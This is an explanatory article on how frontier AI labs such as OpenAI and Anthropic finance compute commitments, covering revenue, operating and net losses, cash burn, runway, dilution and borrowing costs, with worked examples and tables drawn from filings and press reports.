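# Financing of frontier AI labs: cash burn, lease and power commitments, and the revenue needed to meet them

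## What does a frontier lab pay for, and how are its finances measured?

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Its largest expense is compute, the chips in powered data centres that it uses to train models and run them for customers. Data centres take years to build, so a lab signs for capacity long before it knows what the models running there will earn. By November 2026 Anthropic had committed to $900.9bn in purchases and leases, mostly for compute and some lasting until 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $17bn, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

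### Who owns the labs, and what they publish

OpenAI is a private company and has postponed its stock market listing to 2027. Until then, it depends on revenue from customers and whatever money investors agree to put in. One of those investors, Microsoft, is also its largest supplier of compute. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* identified this overlap as a main feature of OpenAI's accounts.

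Anthropic was private too until 19 November 2026, when its shares began trading on the Nasdaq. It raised $81.3bn at $83 a share, the largest initial public offering in history, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The buyers got little control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), each public share carries one vote, while a company belonging to the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees have no financial stake, generally picks the majority of the board.

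xAI, Elon Musk's lab, sits inside SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company, which listed in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.77tn, as Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent, and Meta runs its AI work in the same company as Facebook and Instagram. Both parents have large advertising profits to draw on, so their labs need not court investors of their own. The parents may still do so: Google announced plans to raise $80bn for its AI build-out, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Among the smaller developers, Mistral in France is private, while MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, has used their listing documents to work out what they spend on compute.

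A company's first sale of shares to the general public is an initial public offering, or IPO. In the United States, the company must first file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. Its main part, the prospectus, describes the business, its risks, its accounts and its large obligations. SEC staff review the disclosure, but the agency does not endorse the shares. Existing shareholders can sell alongside the company and keep the proceeds from their own shares, as some of Anthropic's did, so the company may not receive all the money raised.

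Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. It published the S-1 on 26 October, with the price still blank, and amended it on 2 November to add third-quarter results. A first amendment usually either answers comments from SEC staff or updates the accounts, as Rijo (2026) explained in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The figures for 2023 to 2025 are audited, but those for 2026, which are the largest and most recent, are not.

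Private companies in the United States have no general duty to publish their accounts. They show them to investors, and outsiders see them when somebody passes them on. OpenAI's results for 2025 became public this way. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron) draws on audited documents that the Financial Times verified, and *OpenAI's First Half Results* (Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg) takes earlier figures from the company's disclosures to shareholders. Auditing makes the annual totals fairly reliable, but readers of a leak see only the figures a journalist chose to print, without the notes on contracts and risks that a prospectus must include. The finances of labs inside larger companies can be even harder to see, because the parent's accounts mix the lab's costs with those of its other businesses.

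### What the money buys

Labs use compute for training and inference. Training produces a model by adjusting billions of internal values until the model predicts its data well. Inference is running the finished model each time somebody uses it. The final training run, which produces the named product, follows a long series of experiments at various scales. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found that these earlier stages account for most R&D compute spending, based on data from only three companies.

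A lab pays for research and training before the resulting model earns anything, and that cost does not depend on how many people later use the model. Inference costs, however, rise with use. A lab can therefore make money on every customer and still lose money overall if the margin on those customers does not cover the cost of developing the next model.

OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34bn, according to figures Zitron published. About 56% went to research and development, 17% to sales and marketing, 5% to administration and 22% to "cost of revenue", the accounting term for the cost of delivering the product. Cost of revenue was probably mostly inference, since about four-fifths of it went to Microsoft. Accountants spread salaries across all four categories, so staff costs are not listed separately. Anthropic's split looks similar where the two can be compared. Less than a third of the $8.9bn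 it spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, according to the estimate in Downing (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI's capital spending (money for buildings and equipment that it will own) was $46m in the first quarter of 2026. Dina (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* that this was less than the capital spending of Salesforce, which sells software. Anthropic spent $482m on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, about a twentieth of its compute bill for the same months.

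Renting a data centre suits a lab that is short of cash, because the lab pays as it goes instead of at the start, and somebody else raises the construction money. Renting also lets a lab put off choosing its chips, which become outdated quickly. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) quotes Anthropic describing its strategy as being "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments", accelerators being AI chips. The drawback is that the lab depends on its suppliers. Anthropic's three main cloud suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are also its investors, customers and competitors, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

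A lab can rent compute on short contracts, which a cautious lab might prefer, but they cost more than long ones. Rijo reported that Anthropic bought $5.0bn of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026 and told investors that it cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year deals. To get the lower price, a lab has to give up flexibility and commit to years of fixed payments.

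### Revenue, losses and cash

Revenue is what a company earns from customers over a period. Fast-growing labs often quote annualised revenue, or run rate, which scales a recent month or quarter up to a year and so includes sales that haven't happened yet. OpenAI claimed $20bn of annualised revenue in 2025, but its actual revenue for the year was $13.07bn. Growth alone could produce that gap, which Gizmodo attributed to "funky business math". A $20bn run rate requires only one month of about $1.7bn. OpenAI's average month in 2025 brought in $1.1bn, and a company that grows all year can end the year well above its monthly average.

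Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues are also hard to compare because the two companies have recorded sales through cloud providers differently. The providers sell both companies' models and keep part of the price. Anthropic records the customer's whole payment as revenue and books the provider's share and the compute as costs. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded only 20% of such sales as revenue and did not pay for the compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. A $100 sale through a cloud provider therefore added $100 to Anthropic's revenue and $20 to OpenAI's. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes from these sales.

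The word "loss" causes more confusion than "revenue" because it can mean an operating loss or a net loss. An operating loss is the loss from running the business, before interest, tax and changes in the value of securities. Net loss includes those items, which can be enormous for a lab, mainly because of how it has raised money. Many investors hold convertible notes, which are loans they can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends $1bn against a right to shares worth $1bn, and the shares then triple in value. The note is now worth $3bn. If the company carries such notes at market value, it must record the extra $2bn as a loss, so its reported loss grows as investors value the company more highly. The $2bn is a non-cash charge, meaning a cost in the accounts for which no money leaves the company in that period.

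OpenAI's 2025 results include three measures of its loss. The operating loss was $20.92bn. A $41.55bn charge for changes in the value of convertible interests and similar securities, along with some smaller items, brought the net loss to $60.35bn. Of that net loss, $38.53bn was attributable to OpenAI itself and the rest to outside holders of stakes within the group. The operating loss is the useful figure for judging whether the business covers its costs.

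Even the operating loss includes costs that use no cash, such as paying staff in shares, and companies often quote an "adjusted" result that excludes them. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7bn, of which $72.4bn was the charge on its convertible notes, and an operating loss of only $693m. Excluding share-based pay and non-cash charitable donations, it had an adjusted profit of $1.6bn, Nolan reported. The adjusted figure is a fair guide to cash but overstates profit, because issuing new shares to staff reduces every other shareholder's percentage stake.

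Cash burn is the amount by which cash paid out exceeds cash taken in over a period, including equipment purchases but excluding money raised from investors and lenders. It differs from the operating loss partly because of share-based pay and partly because of timing, as when a customer pays a year in advance or a supplier waits for payment. Anthropic's operations generated $3.9bn of cash in that same half-year, and it spent $482m on equipment. By this measure, it took in roughly $3.4bn more than it paid out, even though its headline result was one of the largest half-year losses any company has recorded.

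### Runway and commitments: an invented lab

Runway is how long a company's cash will last at its current burn rate without new funding. A hypothetical lab with $24bn in the bank, $10bn in annual revenue and $18bn in annual cash costs burns $8bn a year, so it has three years of runway. If its convertible notes rose in value by $30bn, its net loss would grow by $30bn, but its runway would still be three years.

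Now the lab takes on a data-centre lease at $5bn a year. Its annual burn rises to $13bn, so the same $24bn lasts about 1.8 years instead of three. To get back to three years, the lab needs another $5bn a year. Inference costs 40 cents for every new dollar of sales, so the lab keeps 60 cents and needs about $8.3bn of new revenue, a rise of 83%. If the extra sales cost nothing to serve, revenue would only have to grow by half, to $15bn.

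That only restores the old burn. The coverage ratio measures whether the business can pay for the lease from its own revenue. It is the revenue left after other cash costs, divided by the committed payments due in the same period. If the lease is the invented lab's only long-term contract, the ratio reaches 1 when revenue exceeds the other cash costs by $5bn. Until then, investors are paying some or all of the rent.

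The calculation is crude because it holds revenue and costs constant, when both can double in a year at a real lab, and it assumes that the lab can spend all its cash before anyone gets worried. But it shows that signing one contract can reduce how long a company's cash lasts by more than a year.

The effect is easy to miss because reported burn doesn't rise until the rent begins. If the lab signs today for a building that opens in twelve months, its reported burn stays at $8bn for the first year. It has $16bn left when the rent begins and runs out of cash about 2.2 years from now.

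A balance sheet lists what a company owns and owes on a given date, but it can omit much of what the company has committed to pay later. A liability is an amount the company already owes, such as a loan or an unpaid bill for chips it has used. A commitment is a contractual promise to pay in the future. Under US accounting rules, a tenant generally records a lease liability only when the landlord makes the property available, and a contract to buy cloud services usually stays off the balance sheet until the supplier delivers. On 31 March 2026, OpenAI had no debt, less than $750m of lease liabilities and about $665bn of purchase commitments, most of them for compute, according to Dina's account of financial statements that The Information had reviewed.

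## How much do the labs earn, and how much cash do they burn?

In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of about $10bn and an operating loss of about $13.5bn, while Anthropic had revenue of $17bn and an operating loss of $567m. The two were much more alike in 2025, when each had an operating loss of more than $1.50 per dollar of revenue.

The evidence is better for Anthropic, which has published its accounts, than for OpenAI. OpenAI's figures for 2025 come from its leaked audited accounts, but those for 2026 come from press reports based on documents written for investors or on unnamed people who know the company's finances.

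### OpenAI's three losses for 2025

The leaked OpenAI accounts that Zitron obtained cover both 2024 and 2025. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that revenue rose from $3.7bn to $13.07bn, beating an internal target of $10bn. Costs rose from $12.48bn to $34bn. The operating loss grew from $8.78bn to $20.92bn, but fell from $2.37 to $1.60 per dollar of revenue.

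Some of that revenue came from OpenAI's shareholders. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, paid it $867m and Microsoft paid it $303m. Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up* puts these payments at about 9% of the total. OpenAI paid Microsoft much more, $17.2bn, which was half of everything OpenAI spent.

Press reports have variously put OpenAI's 2025 loss at about $39bn, $21bn or $8bn. The first two figures come from the same audited accounts. The table runs from revenue to the final net loss. Its figures are Zitron's, except the $2.12bn for interest and other items, which is calculated from the other lines.

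| OpenAI, 2025 (audited, leaked) | $bn |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 13.07 |
| Costs and expenses | −34.0 |
| **Operating loss** | **−20.92** |
| Change in value of convertible interests and warrants | −41.55 |
| Interest and other items, net | +2.12 |
| **Net loss of the whole group** | **−60.35** |
| Part allotted to "noncontrolling members capital" | +17.87 |
| Part allotted to redeemable noncontrolling interests | +3.95 |
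| **Net loss attributable to OpenAI** | **−38.53** |

Noncontrolling interests are stakes that outsiders hold in companies within the group. OpenAI's 2024 accounts also attribute $3.74bn of the year's loss to "noncontrolling members capital". Zitron could not tell how OpenAI calculated that figure and declined to guess.

The $8bn figure is harder to reconcile with the accounts. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) removed the accounting adjustment for investors' stakes from the net loss of nearly $39bn, which brought the loss "closer to $8 billion". That implies an adjustment of about $30bn, but the charge in the accounts is $41.55bn. Removing the full charge would turn the $38.53bn net loss into a $3bn profit, which makes no sense for a company with a $21bn operating loss.

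The most likely explanation is that the outside holders bore part of the charge. If they took about $11bn of it, OpenAI's share was about $30bn, which is consistent with the $8bn figure. They must then also have absorbed nearly $11bn of the group's ordinary losses. Zitron's figures do not include this split, so it is an inference.

TechSpot thought that the $8bn loss better reflected the underlying business, but that figure understates the cost of running OpenAI because it leaves out losses allotted to outside holders. The whole group lost $18.8bn excluding the revaluation charge, and allotting part of that loss to others on paper doesn't reduce the group's spending.

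OpenAI also burned about $8bn of cash in 2025, according to *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Cash burn is a different measure that happens to give a similar number. Burn was nearly $13bn smaller than the operating loss, and the published line items account for only part of the gap. For example, OpenAI owed Microsoft $3.64bn at the end of the year, so it had recorded some costs that it had not yet paid.

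In the summer of 2025 OpenAI showed investors a plan for the year with $13bn of sales, about $22bn of spending and a loss of $9bn, as Fortune (2025) reported from documents that The Wall Street Journal had obtained. The planned loss is close to the $8bn that OpenAI burned, which suggests that the plan counted cash rather than accounting costs. If so, OpenAI roughly met the plan, even though its audited costs of $34bn were $12bn higher than the planned spending.

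OpenAI finished 2025 with just over $50bn of assets, almost half of it cash. Cape Fear Advisors divided roughly $25bn of cash by the operating loss and estimated that it would last about one year. At the actual cash burn of $8bn a year, it would have lasted three years. Both estimates were soon out of date, because OpenAI closed a $122bn funding round in March 2026 and its spending then rose sharply.

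### OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly 50% higher than in the second quarter and almost three times higher than a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The article credited new models, lower prices and AI agents that automate customers' work. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* described the increase as a rebound from slower growth. The quarterly figure measures actual sales, so it is more reliable than OpenAI's annualised revenue, which the company had to correct in October.

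*OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) put the company's operating loss for the quarter at $10.9bn, up from $10.1bn in the second quarter, while the Financial Times reported about $13.5bn. The smaller figure excludes $2.6bn of share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese account of The Wall Street Journal's report. Adding that pay brings the loss to $13.5bn. No accounts for the quarter are public, but the operating loss is probably about right because the two newspapers' figures are compatible.

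Excluding share-based pay, OpenAI lost $1.50 per dollar of revenue in the second quarter and $1.09 in the third. Including it, the third-quarter loss was about $1.35 per dollar of revenue, down from $1.60 in 2025. OpenAI's losses are shrinking relative to its revenue, but the dollar amount it has to finance is growing each quarter.

OpenAI's cash burn has grown faster than its operating loss, from less than half the loss in 2025 to about the same size by late 2026. The company burned $3.7bn in the first quarter of 2026, well below the pace of its February forecast of $25bn for the year. By December it expected to burn $45bn, about 80% more than the forecast, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), which cited people familiar with the company's finances. That would mean burning about $41bn over the last three quarters, or nearly $14bn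 a quarter.

The overrun came mainly from large compute contracts and hardware development, including a custom chip code-named Jalapeno and a consumer device. Weak sales were not a cause, since 杨 reported that OpenAI now expects 2026 revenue of $35bn, about 16% above its earlier forecast. If both comparisons are with the same plan, revenue is about $5bn above plan and cash burn is $20bn above it, so cash spending must exceed the plan by roughly $25bn.

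### Five years of forecast burn

OpenAI's longer-term forecast of its cash burn, however, has fallen. In May 2026 it projected a total burn of about $305bn from 2026 to 2030. By July the projection was $278bn, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026), which cites a Financial Times report on a leaked presentation. The presentation was for a computing deal, so OpenAI wanted to persuade its readers that it could pay.

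Over the same five years, planned spending on compute and infrastructure was $856bn in the July version, compared with a public target of around $600bn for compute in February. The two totals may not cover the same things. Spending can rise while projected burn falls, Stan explained, because OpenAI's partners finance much of the construction. When a partner borrows to build a data centre, OpenAI pays later, as rent. Some of that rent will come due after 2030, so a five-year burn figure leaves it out.

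No new five-year total had come out by early December, but there were new figures for the first two years. OpenAI expects to burn another $40bn in 2027, bringing the total for 2026 and 2027 to $85bn. In June, Cape Fear Advisors had cited projections of $25bn to $27bn for 2026 and $57bn to $63bn for 2027, a total of $82bn to $90bn. The two-year total has hardly changed, but OpenAI now expects more of the burn to fall in 2026 and less in 2027.

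Whether it can is uncertain. The forecast for 2027 assumes that revenue will triple that year (Dina 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'*). If revenue falls short and the compute contracts are fixed, most of the shortfall will add to cash burn. OpenAI's record is also discouraging, since its forecast for 2026 lasted less than ten months.

OpenAI had more than $100bn of cash at the end of September 2026. If it burns $14bn in the fourth quarter and $40bn in 2027, it will have about $46bn left at the start of 2028 without new money. If the July total still holds, it will burn another $193bn from 2028 to 2030, or about $64bn a year. The cash would then run out in the autumn of 2028, and OpenAI would need to raise nearly $150bn more to reach the end of 2030.

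These rough sums give a fair indication of how much of the plan is not yet funded. An early version of the plan followed the same pattern, with OpenAI expecting an operating loss of about $74bn in 2028 and then meaningful profits by 2030, according to Fortune.

### Anthropic's results

Anthropic's revenue grew 12-fold in 2025, to nearly $4.6bn. Its operating loss widened from $2.98bn to $8.06bn, and compute and infrastructure made up $7.33bn of its $12.65bn in operating expenses. Reuters took these figures from a draft filing, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). The published S-1 lists revenue of $4.585bn, according to the research firm Sacra. About $34bn of Anthropic's $42bn net loss came from the rising value of its convertible notes.

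Anthropic's operating loss in 2025 was $1.76 for each dollar of revenue, proportionally worse than OpenAI's. Its revenue then rose from $4.7bn in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6bn in the second. An operating loss of about $1.7bn turned into a profit of $974m, the company's first (Williams, 2026, *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*).

Anthropic's operating profit turned into a loss in the third quarter, when revenue rose by $5.4bn, to $17bn, but operating expenses rose by $6.9bn, to $17.5bn. Rijo reported that the amended S-1 attributes the loss mainly to the $5.0bn of compute that Anthropic bought at short notice and a $2.0bn non-cash charge for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations.

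Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4bn. But any fair measure of the business must include the short-term compute, because Anthropic paid cash for it and used it to serve customers and researchers. Anthropic expects to replace this compute with cheaper capacity. Price cuts and contractual discounts also reduced revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600m, according to Nolan.

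Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out share-based pay and charitable charges, fell from 19% to 15%. Before the amended filing, Bloomberg had reported leaked third-quarter figures of $16.8bn in revenue and an 11% adjusted margin, which *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) repeated. The leaked revenue was within 1% of the filed number, but the leaked margin was four percentage points too low. OpenAI's reported margins could be off by as much.

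Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104bn, of which $94bn was an accounting charge for financing agreements, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Most of the loss therefore had little bearing on the company's ability to pay its bills.

Anthropic's cash flow looks better. 杨 reported that the company generated $3.9bn from operations in the first half of the year and had a positive cash flow of $2.6bn in the third quarter. The third-quarter figure is close to Anthropic's adjusted profit of about $2.5bn, as expected if the costs excluded from that profit used no cash.

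Anthropic had $20.28bn in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2025. By 30 September 2026, before its stock market listing, it had $146.6bn available, including an undrawn credit line. Nearly all the money came from investors. Mowshowitz calculated from the S-1 that Anthropic had raised $141bn since its founding in 2021 and still had $131bn, which would mean it has used up about $10bn. OpenAI expects to burn more than four times as much in 2026 alone.

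Anthropic had an operating loss of about $1.3bn over the first nine months of 2026, and it warned in its S-1 that it expects its losses to continue. Mowshowitz called the company profitable, which is true of its cash flow and its adjusted result but not of its operating result.

Anthropic reportedly pays xAI, a rival lab, $1.25bn a month for compute under a contract revealed in SpaceX's listing documents, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Over a full year that would be $15bn, more than OpenAI's revenue in 2025. Anthropic can cancel most of its agreements with xAI, which makes this income less secure. Still, a lab that builds its own data centres can earn money from them even when a rival's models attract the customers.

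### Why the two labs' results differ

OpenAI and Anthropic can be compared most closely in the third quarter of 2026. In the table, OpenAI's figures come from press reports, and Anthropic's come from its filings and are unaudited. OpenAI's total costs and Anthropic's adjusted result and share-based pay are calculated from the other figures.

| Third quarter of 2026, $bn | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
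| Revenue | 10.0 | 17.0 |
| Operating costs | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Adjusted operating result | −10.9 | about +2.5 |
| Share-based pay | 2.6 | about 1.1 |
| Donation charge | none reported | 2.0 |
| Operating loss | 13.5 | 0.6 |

OpenAI's operating loss was about $13bn larger than Anthropic's, roughly $7bn from lower revenue and $6bn from higher costs. The split is approximate because Anthropic records cloud sales in a way that raises its revenue and costs by the same amount.

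Anthropic's result was better than OpenAI's because its revenue grew much faster, even though its costs also grew faster. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was nearly 15 times its quarterly average for 2025, while its costs were about five and a half times as high. OpenAI's revenue was about three times its 2025 quarterly average, and its costs were less than three times as high.

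Most of those customers are businesses, many of which use Claude to write software. Unlike people on flat monthly subscriptions, businesses pay more when they give AI agents more work. In September 2026, Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as they had a year earlier (a net revenue retention of about 900%), which accounted for most of the company's 12-fold growth over the year. Rijo also reported that about 250 customers had each brought in more than $10m over the previous twelve months.

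Customers' rapidly rising spending can also fall quickly, because many of Anthropic's largest customers have no long-term contracts. The top five supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic also estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue that year, or roughly $2bn, came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies.

OpenAI built its business around consumers. More than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, but only about 50 million pay for it, TechSpot reported, which leaves about 17 free users for every subscriber. Free users add inference costs, and they brought in no revenue until OpenAI introduced advertising in February 2026. In August, advertising was on course for $1bn a year, which is small compared with a cash burn of $45bn.

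Free users, a popular explanation for OpenAI's losses, account for only part of them. Serving all customers, free and paying, cost at most $7.5bn in 2025, if the accounts put all of inference under cost of revenue. Without that cost, OpenAI would still have had an operating loss of $13.4bn. The marketing budget could include some of the cost of free users, but little of that budget could have paid for compute from OpenAI's main supplier, Microsoft, which received only $527m of it.

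Research was the larger cause. OpenAI spent $19.18bn on research and development in 2025, 50% more than Anthropic's total spending. OpenAI has chosen to spend more on research than its sales can yet support. It could cut this spending faster than the cost of serving its users, but it would risk falling behind with its next model.

The difference in customers is also narrowing. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in November that the company's business sales had doubled in the third quarter and now made up more than half of revenue. OpenAI cut its prices to win some of its business customers, so the new revenue may have lower margins.

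Both labs leave most of the construction cost of data centres to others, so their payment arrangements do little to explain the gap in cash flow. Those arrangements do affect how long Anthropic's lead will last. AP reported that $70bn of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure commitments falls due within twelve months. That is slightly more than a year of Anthropic's revenue at the third quarter's rate, and it excludes staff and other costs.

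## Why does a lab that burns cash depend on investor confidence?

A lab that spends more than it takes in has to raise new money before its cash runs out, and the investors who provide that money rely on others to provide more later. OpenAI's forecasts imply a shortfall of nearly $150bn by the end of 2030. Anyone who buys its shares now gets no interest and no repayment date. Unless revenue grows much faster than OpenAI plans, the shares will keep their value only if other investors keep funding the company.

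Suppose a fund is considering buying shares in a lab that will need another funding round in two years. If that round succeeds, the fund's shares will double in value. If it fails, the lab will have to sell itself cheaply and the fund will get back 20 cents on the dollar. The fund wants to get back at least $1.30 per dollar on average, so it should invest only if it thinks the next round has at least about a 61% chance of success. It can expect $1.46 per dollar if the chance is 70%, but only $1.19 if the chance is 55%.

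A fund may decide not to invest in a lab because it expects other investors to stay out, even if the lab's products and customers haven't changed. Its decision then gives the next investor a reason to lower its own estimate of the lab's chances of raising money, so doubt about a lab's funding can cause the shortage that investors feared.

### Bank runs and funding rounds

Economists first analysed this kind of self-fulfilling doubt by studying banks. In *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, Diamond and Dybvig (1983) modelled a bank that lets depositors withdraw at any time but invests their money in assets that take years to pay off.

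Suppose 100 people each deposit $1 in a bank. The bank's investments return $2 per dollar after two years, but only $1 if the bank sells them after one. The bank promises $1.10 to anyone who withdraws after a year. If 25 people withdraw then, the bank sells $27.50 of its investments to pay them, and the other 75 get about $1.93 each a year later. If all 100 withdraw, the bank owes $110 but can raise only $100, so it can pay about 90 people in full and the rest get almost nothing. Each depositor does best by waiting if the others wait and by withdrawing early if the others do, so a bank with sound investments can fail just because its depositors expect it to.

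He and Xiong (2012), in *Dynamic Debt Runs*, studied a case closer to a lab's, a company whose loans come due at different times. Each lender must decide whether to renew its loan, knowing that other loans will come due while its own money is locked in. A lender who fears that later lenders will refuse to renew has a reason to refuse first, even if the company is still solvent. Rollover risk is the danger that a company will be unable to replace its funding when it needs to. A companion paper, *Rollover Risk and Credit Risk*, showed that having to replace old debt on worse terms can also push a company towards default.

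Each of a lab's funding rounds depends on the next in a similar way. The investors who backed OpenAI in March 2026 needed others to invest in the autumn, and those investors will need buyers when the company goes public. Investors are aware of this, and the Financial Times ranked OpenAI's ability to raise cash as their second-biggest concern, after its valuation, according to The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026).

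### Where the comparison fails

Unlike bank depositors, shareholders generally can't demand their money back. If every investor in OpenAI lost confidence, the company would still have its cash, which was more than $100bn at the end of September. A run can empty a bank in days, but OpenAI's cash falls only as fast as the company spends it, so its managers have about two years to cut costs, increase revenue or wait for investors to regain confidence.

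A bank depositor gains by withdrawing before everyone else, while a new investor in a lab often gains by waiting to see whether others commit and whether the price falls. Doubt therefore tends to stall a funding round rather than start a run. Companies try to counter this by closing a round in stages, so that the first commitments reassure the remaining investors. Existing shareholders may also put in more money to protect what they have already invested, whereas frightened depositors take their money out.

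Finally, a lab can lower its share price, whereas a bank owes its depositors a fixed sum. If the lab in the earlier example halved its valuation, each dollar would buy roughly twice as large a stake, and the fund would then need only about a 25% chance that the next round succeeds. A promising lab can usually find buyers at some price, though its existing owners may be very unhappy with it.

A lab that has signed large fixed contracts is more like a bank, because its landlords, suppliers and lenders can insist on payment. A lab without such commitments could cut its spending to match the money it had.

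### What a lower valuation costs

The share of itself that a lab must sell to raise a given sum depends on its pre-money valuation, the value that the company and its investors put on the business before the new money arrives. The new investors' stake is the amount raised divided by the sum of that valuation and the amount raised. If OpenAI raises $20bn at a pre-money valuation of $1.25tn, it sells 20/1,270 of the company, or about 1.6%. At half the valuation, it sells 20/645, or about 3.1%.

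Someone who owned 1% of the company beforehand would own about 0.98% after the first deal and 0.97% after the second. This reduction, called dilution, is trivial for one $20bn round but much larger for the roughly $150bn that OpenAI may still need by 2030.

| Amount raised | Stake sold at $1.25tn | Stake sold at $625bn | Stake sold at $312.5bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20bn | 1.6% | 3.1% | 6.0% |
| $150bn | 10.7% | 19.4% | 32.4% |

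Existing owners lose money when a company sells new shares for less than they are worth. Dilution at a fair price doesn't make them poorer, because they own a smaller part of a company that has more cash. If OpenAI is worth $1.25tn but sells shares at half that valuation, the new investors pay $20bn for a stake worth about $39bn, and the extra $19bn comes from the existing owners. Managers who believe in their company therefore have good reason to hold out for a high price while they still have plenty of cash.

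Labs have another reason to avoid a down round, a sale of shares at a lower valuation than in the previous round. Stock options granted to staff at the old price may become worthless, and recruits and customers may take the lower valuation as a warning. But a lab that waits too long to accept a lower price may have to negotiate when everyone knows its cash is running out.

### Borrowing without a good credit rating

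A lab could avoid dilution by borrowing. But a lender gets only interest and repayment however successful the lab becomes, so it cares mostly about what happens if the lab does badly. A lab that burns cash has no surplus to pay interest with, and one that rents its data centres has little property to offer as security.

Many lenders use credit ratings, which are agencies' judgements of how likely a borrower is to repay. On the scale that S&P and Fitch use, BBB− and above is investment grade, and BB+ and below is speculative grade, or "junk". Insurers and pension funds often face rules that limit how much junk debt they can hold. A borrower with a junk rating therefore has fewer lenders to choose from and pays more to borrow, as 中财网's *黑石：Anthropic在IPO后或只能获得“垃圾”评级* (2026) explained. Dina reported that OpenAI has no rating from the major agencies, which makes its borrowing expensive.

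Investors demanded a yield of about 8.5% on the $4.4bn of a debt package that depended on Anthropic's own credit, but accepted 5.75% on the rest, which the chipmaker Broadcom had guaranteed. KBRA, one of the smaller rating agencies, rated Anthropic BB+ in June 2026, one step below investment grade. *Anthropic信用评级曝光*, by 许, reports that KBRA used a "risk score" instead of a full financial model because it received Anthropic's revenue and adjusted operating income but not its free cash flow.

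The difference of 2.75 percentage points adds $275m a year in interest on every $10bn borrowed. Part of that difference reflects the more expensive debt's lower priority for repayment, rather than doubts about Anthropic.

In October a similar deal included $18bn of junior debt backed by Anthropic's lease payments, and funds run by the investment firm Blackstone bought half of it at a yield of more than 10%. Lenders demanded more interest than before, although KBRA again gave a BB+ rating and had raised its outlook from stable to positive. The October deal was much larger and came during a market fall, either of which could explain the higher rate. A lab's borrowing costs can therefore rise even when its business has not worsened.

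### OpenAI's autumn round

OpenAI began the autumn in a strong position. In March it had raised $122bn from Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and about two dozen other investors (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). In June it announced that it had confidentially filed for an IPO.

By mid-September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had ruled out an IPO in 2026, and The Information's *OpenAI's Next Round* was describing early talks about a private round at a valuation of $1.2tn or more. OpenAI set out to raise $30bn at a valuation of at least $1.4tn. The IPO was therefore delayed before the fundraising difficulties began, so they cannot have caused the delay.

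In late September, OpenAI indicated to investors that its annualised revenue for the month was approaching $70bn. Investors watch this figure closely because they see it as the clearest sign of demand, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*.

On 8 October, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was close to $50bn, lower than previously reported. OpenAI had produced the higher figure by counting cloud sales in full, as Anthropic does, to allow a direct comparison. It had not lost any customers. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) explained that both methods comply with US accounting rules.

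The lower figure, an annualised $50bn, fits OpenAI's third-quarter results. It requires sales of about $4.2bn in September. Sales averaged $3.3bn a month over the quarter and were growing quickly.

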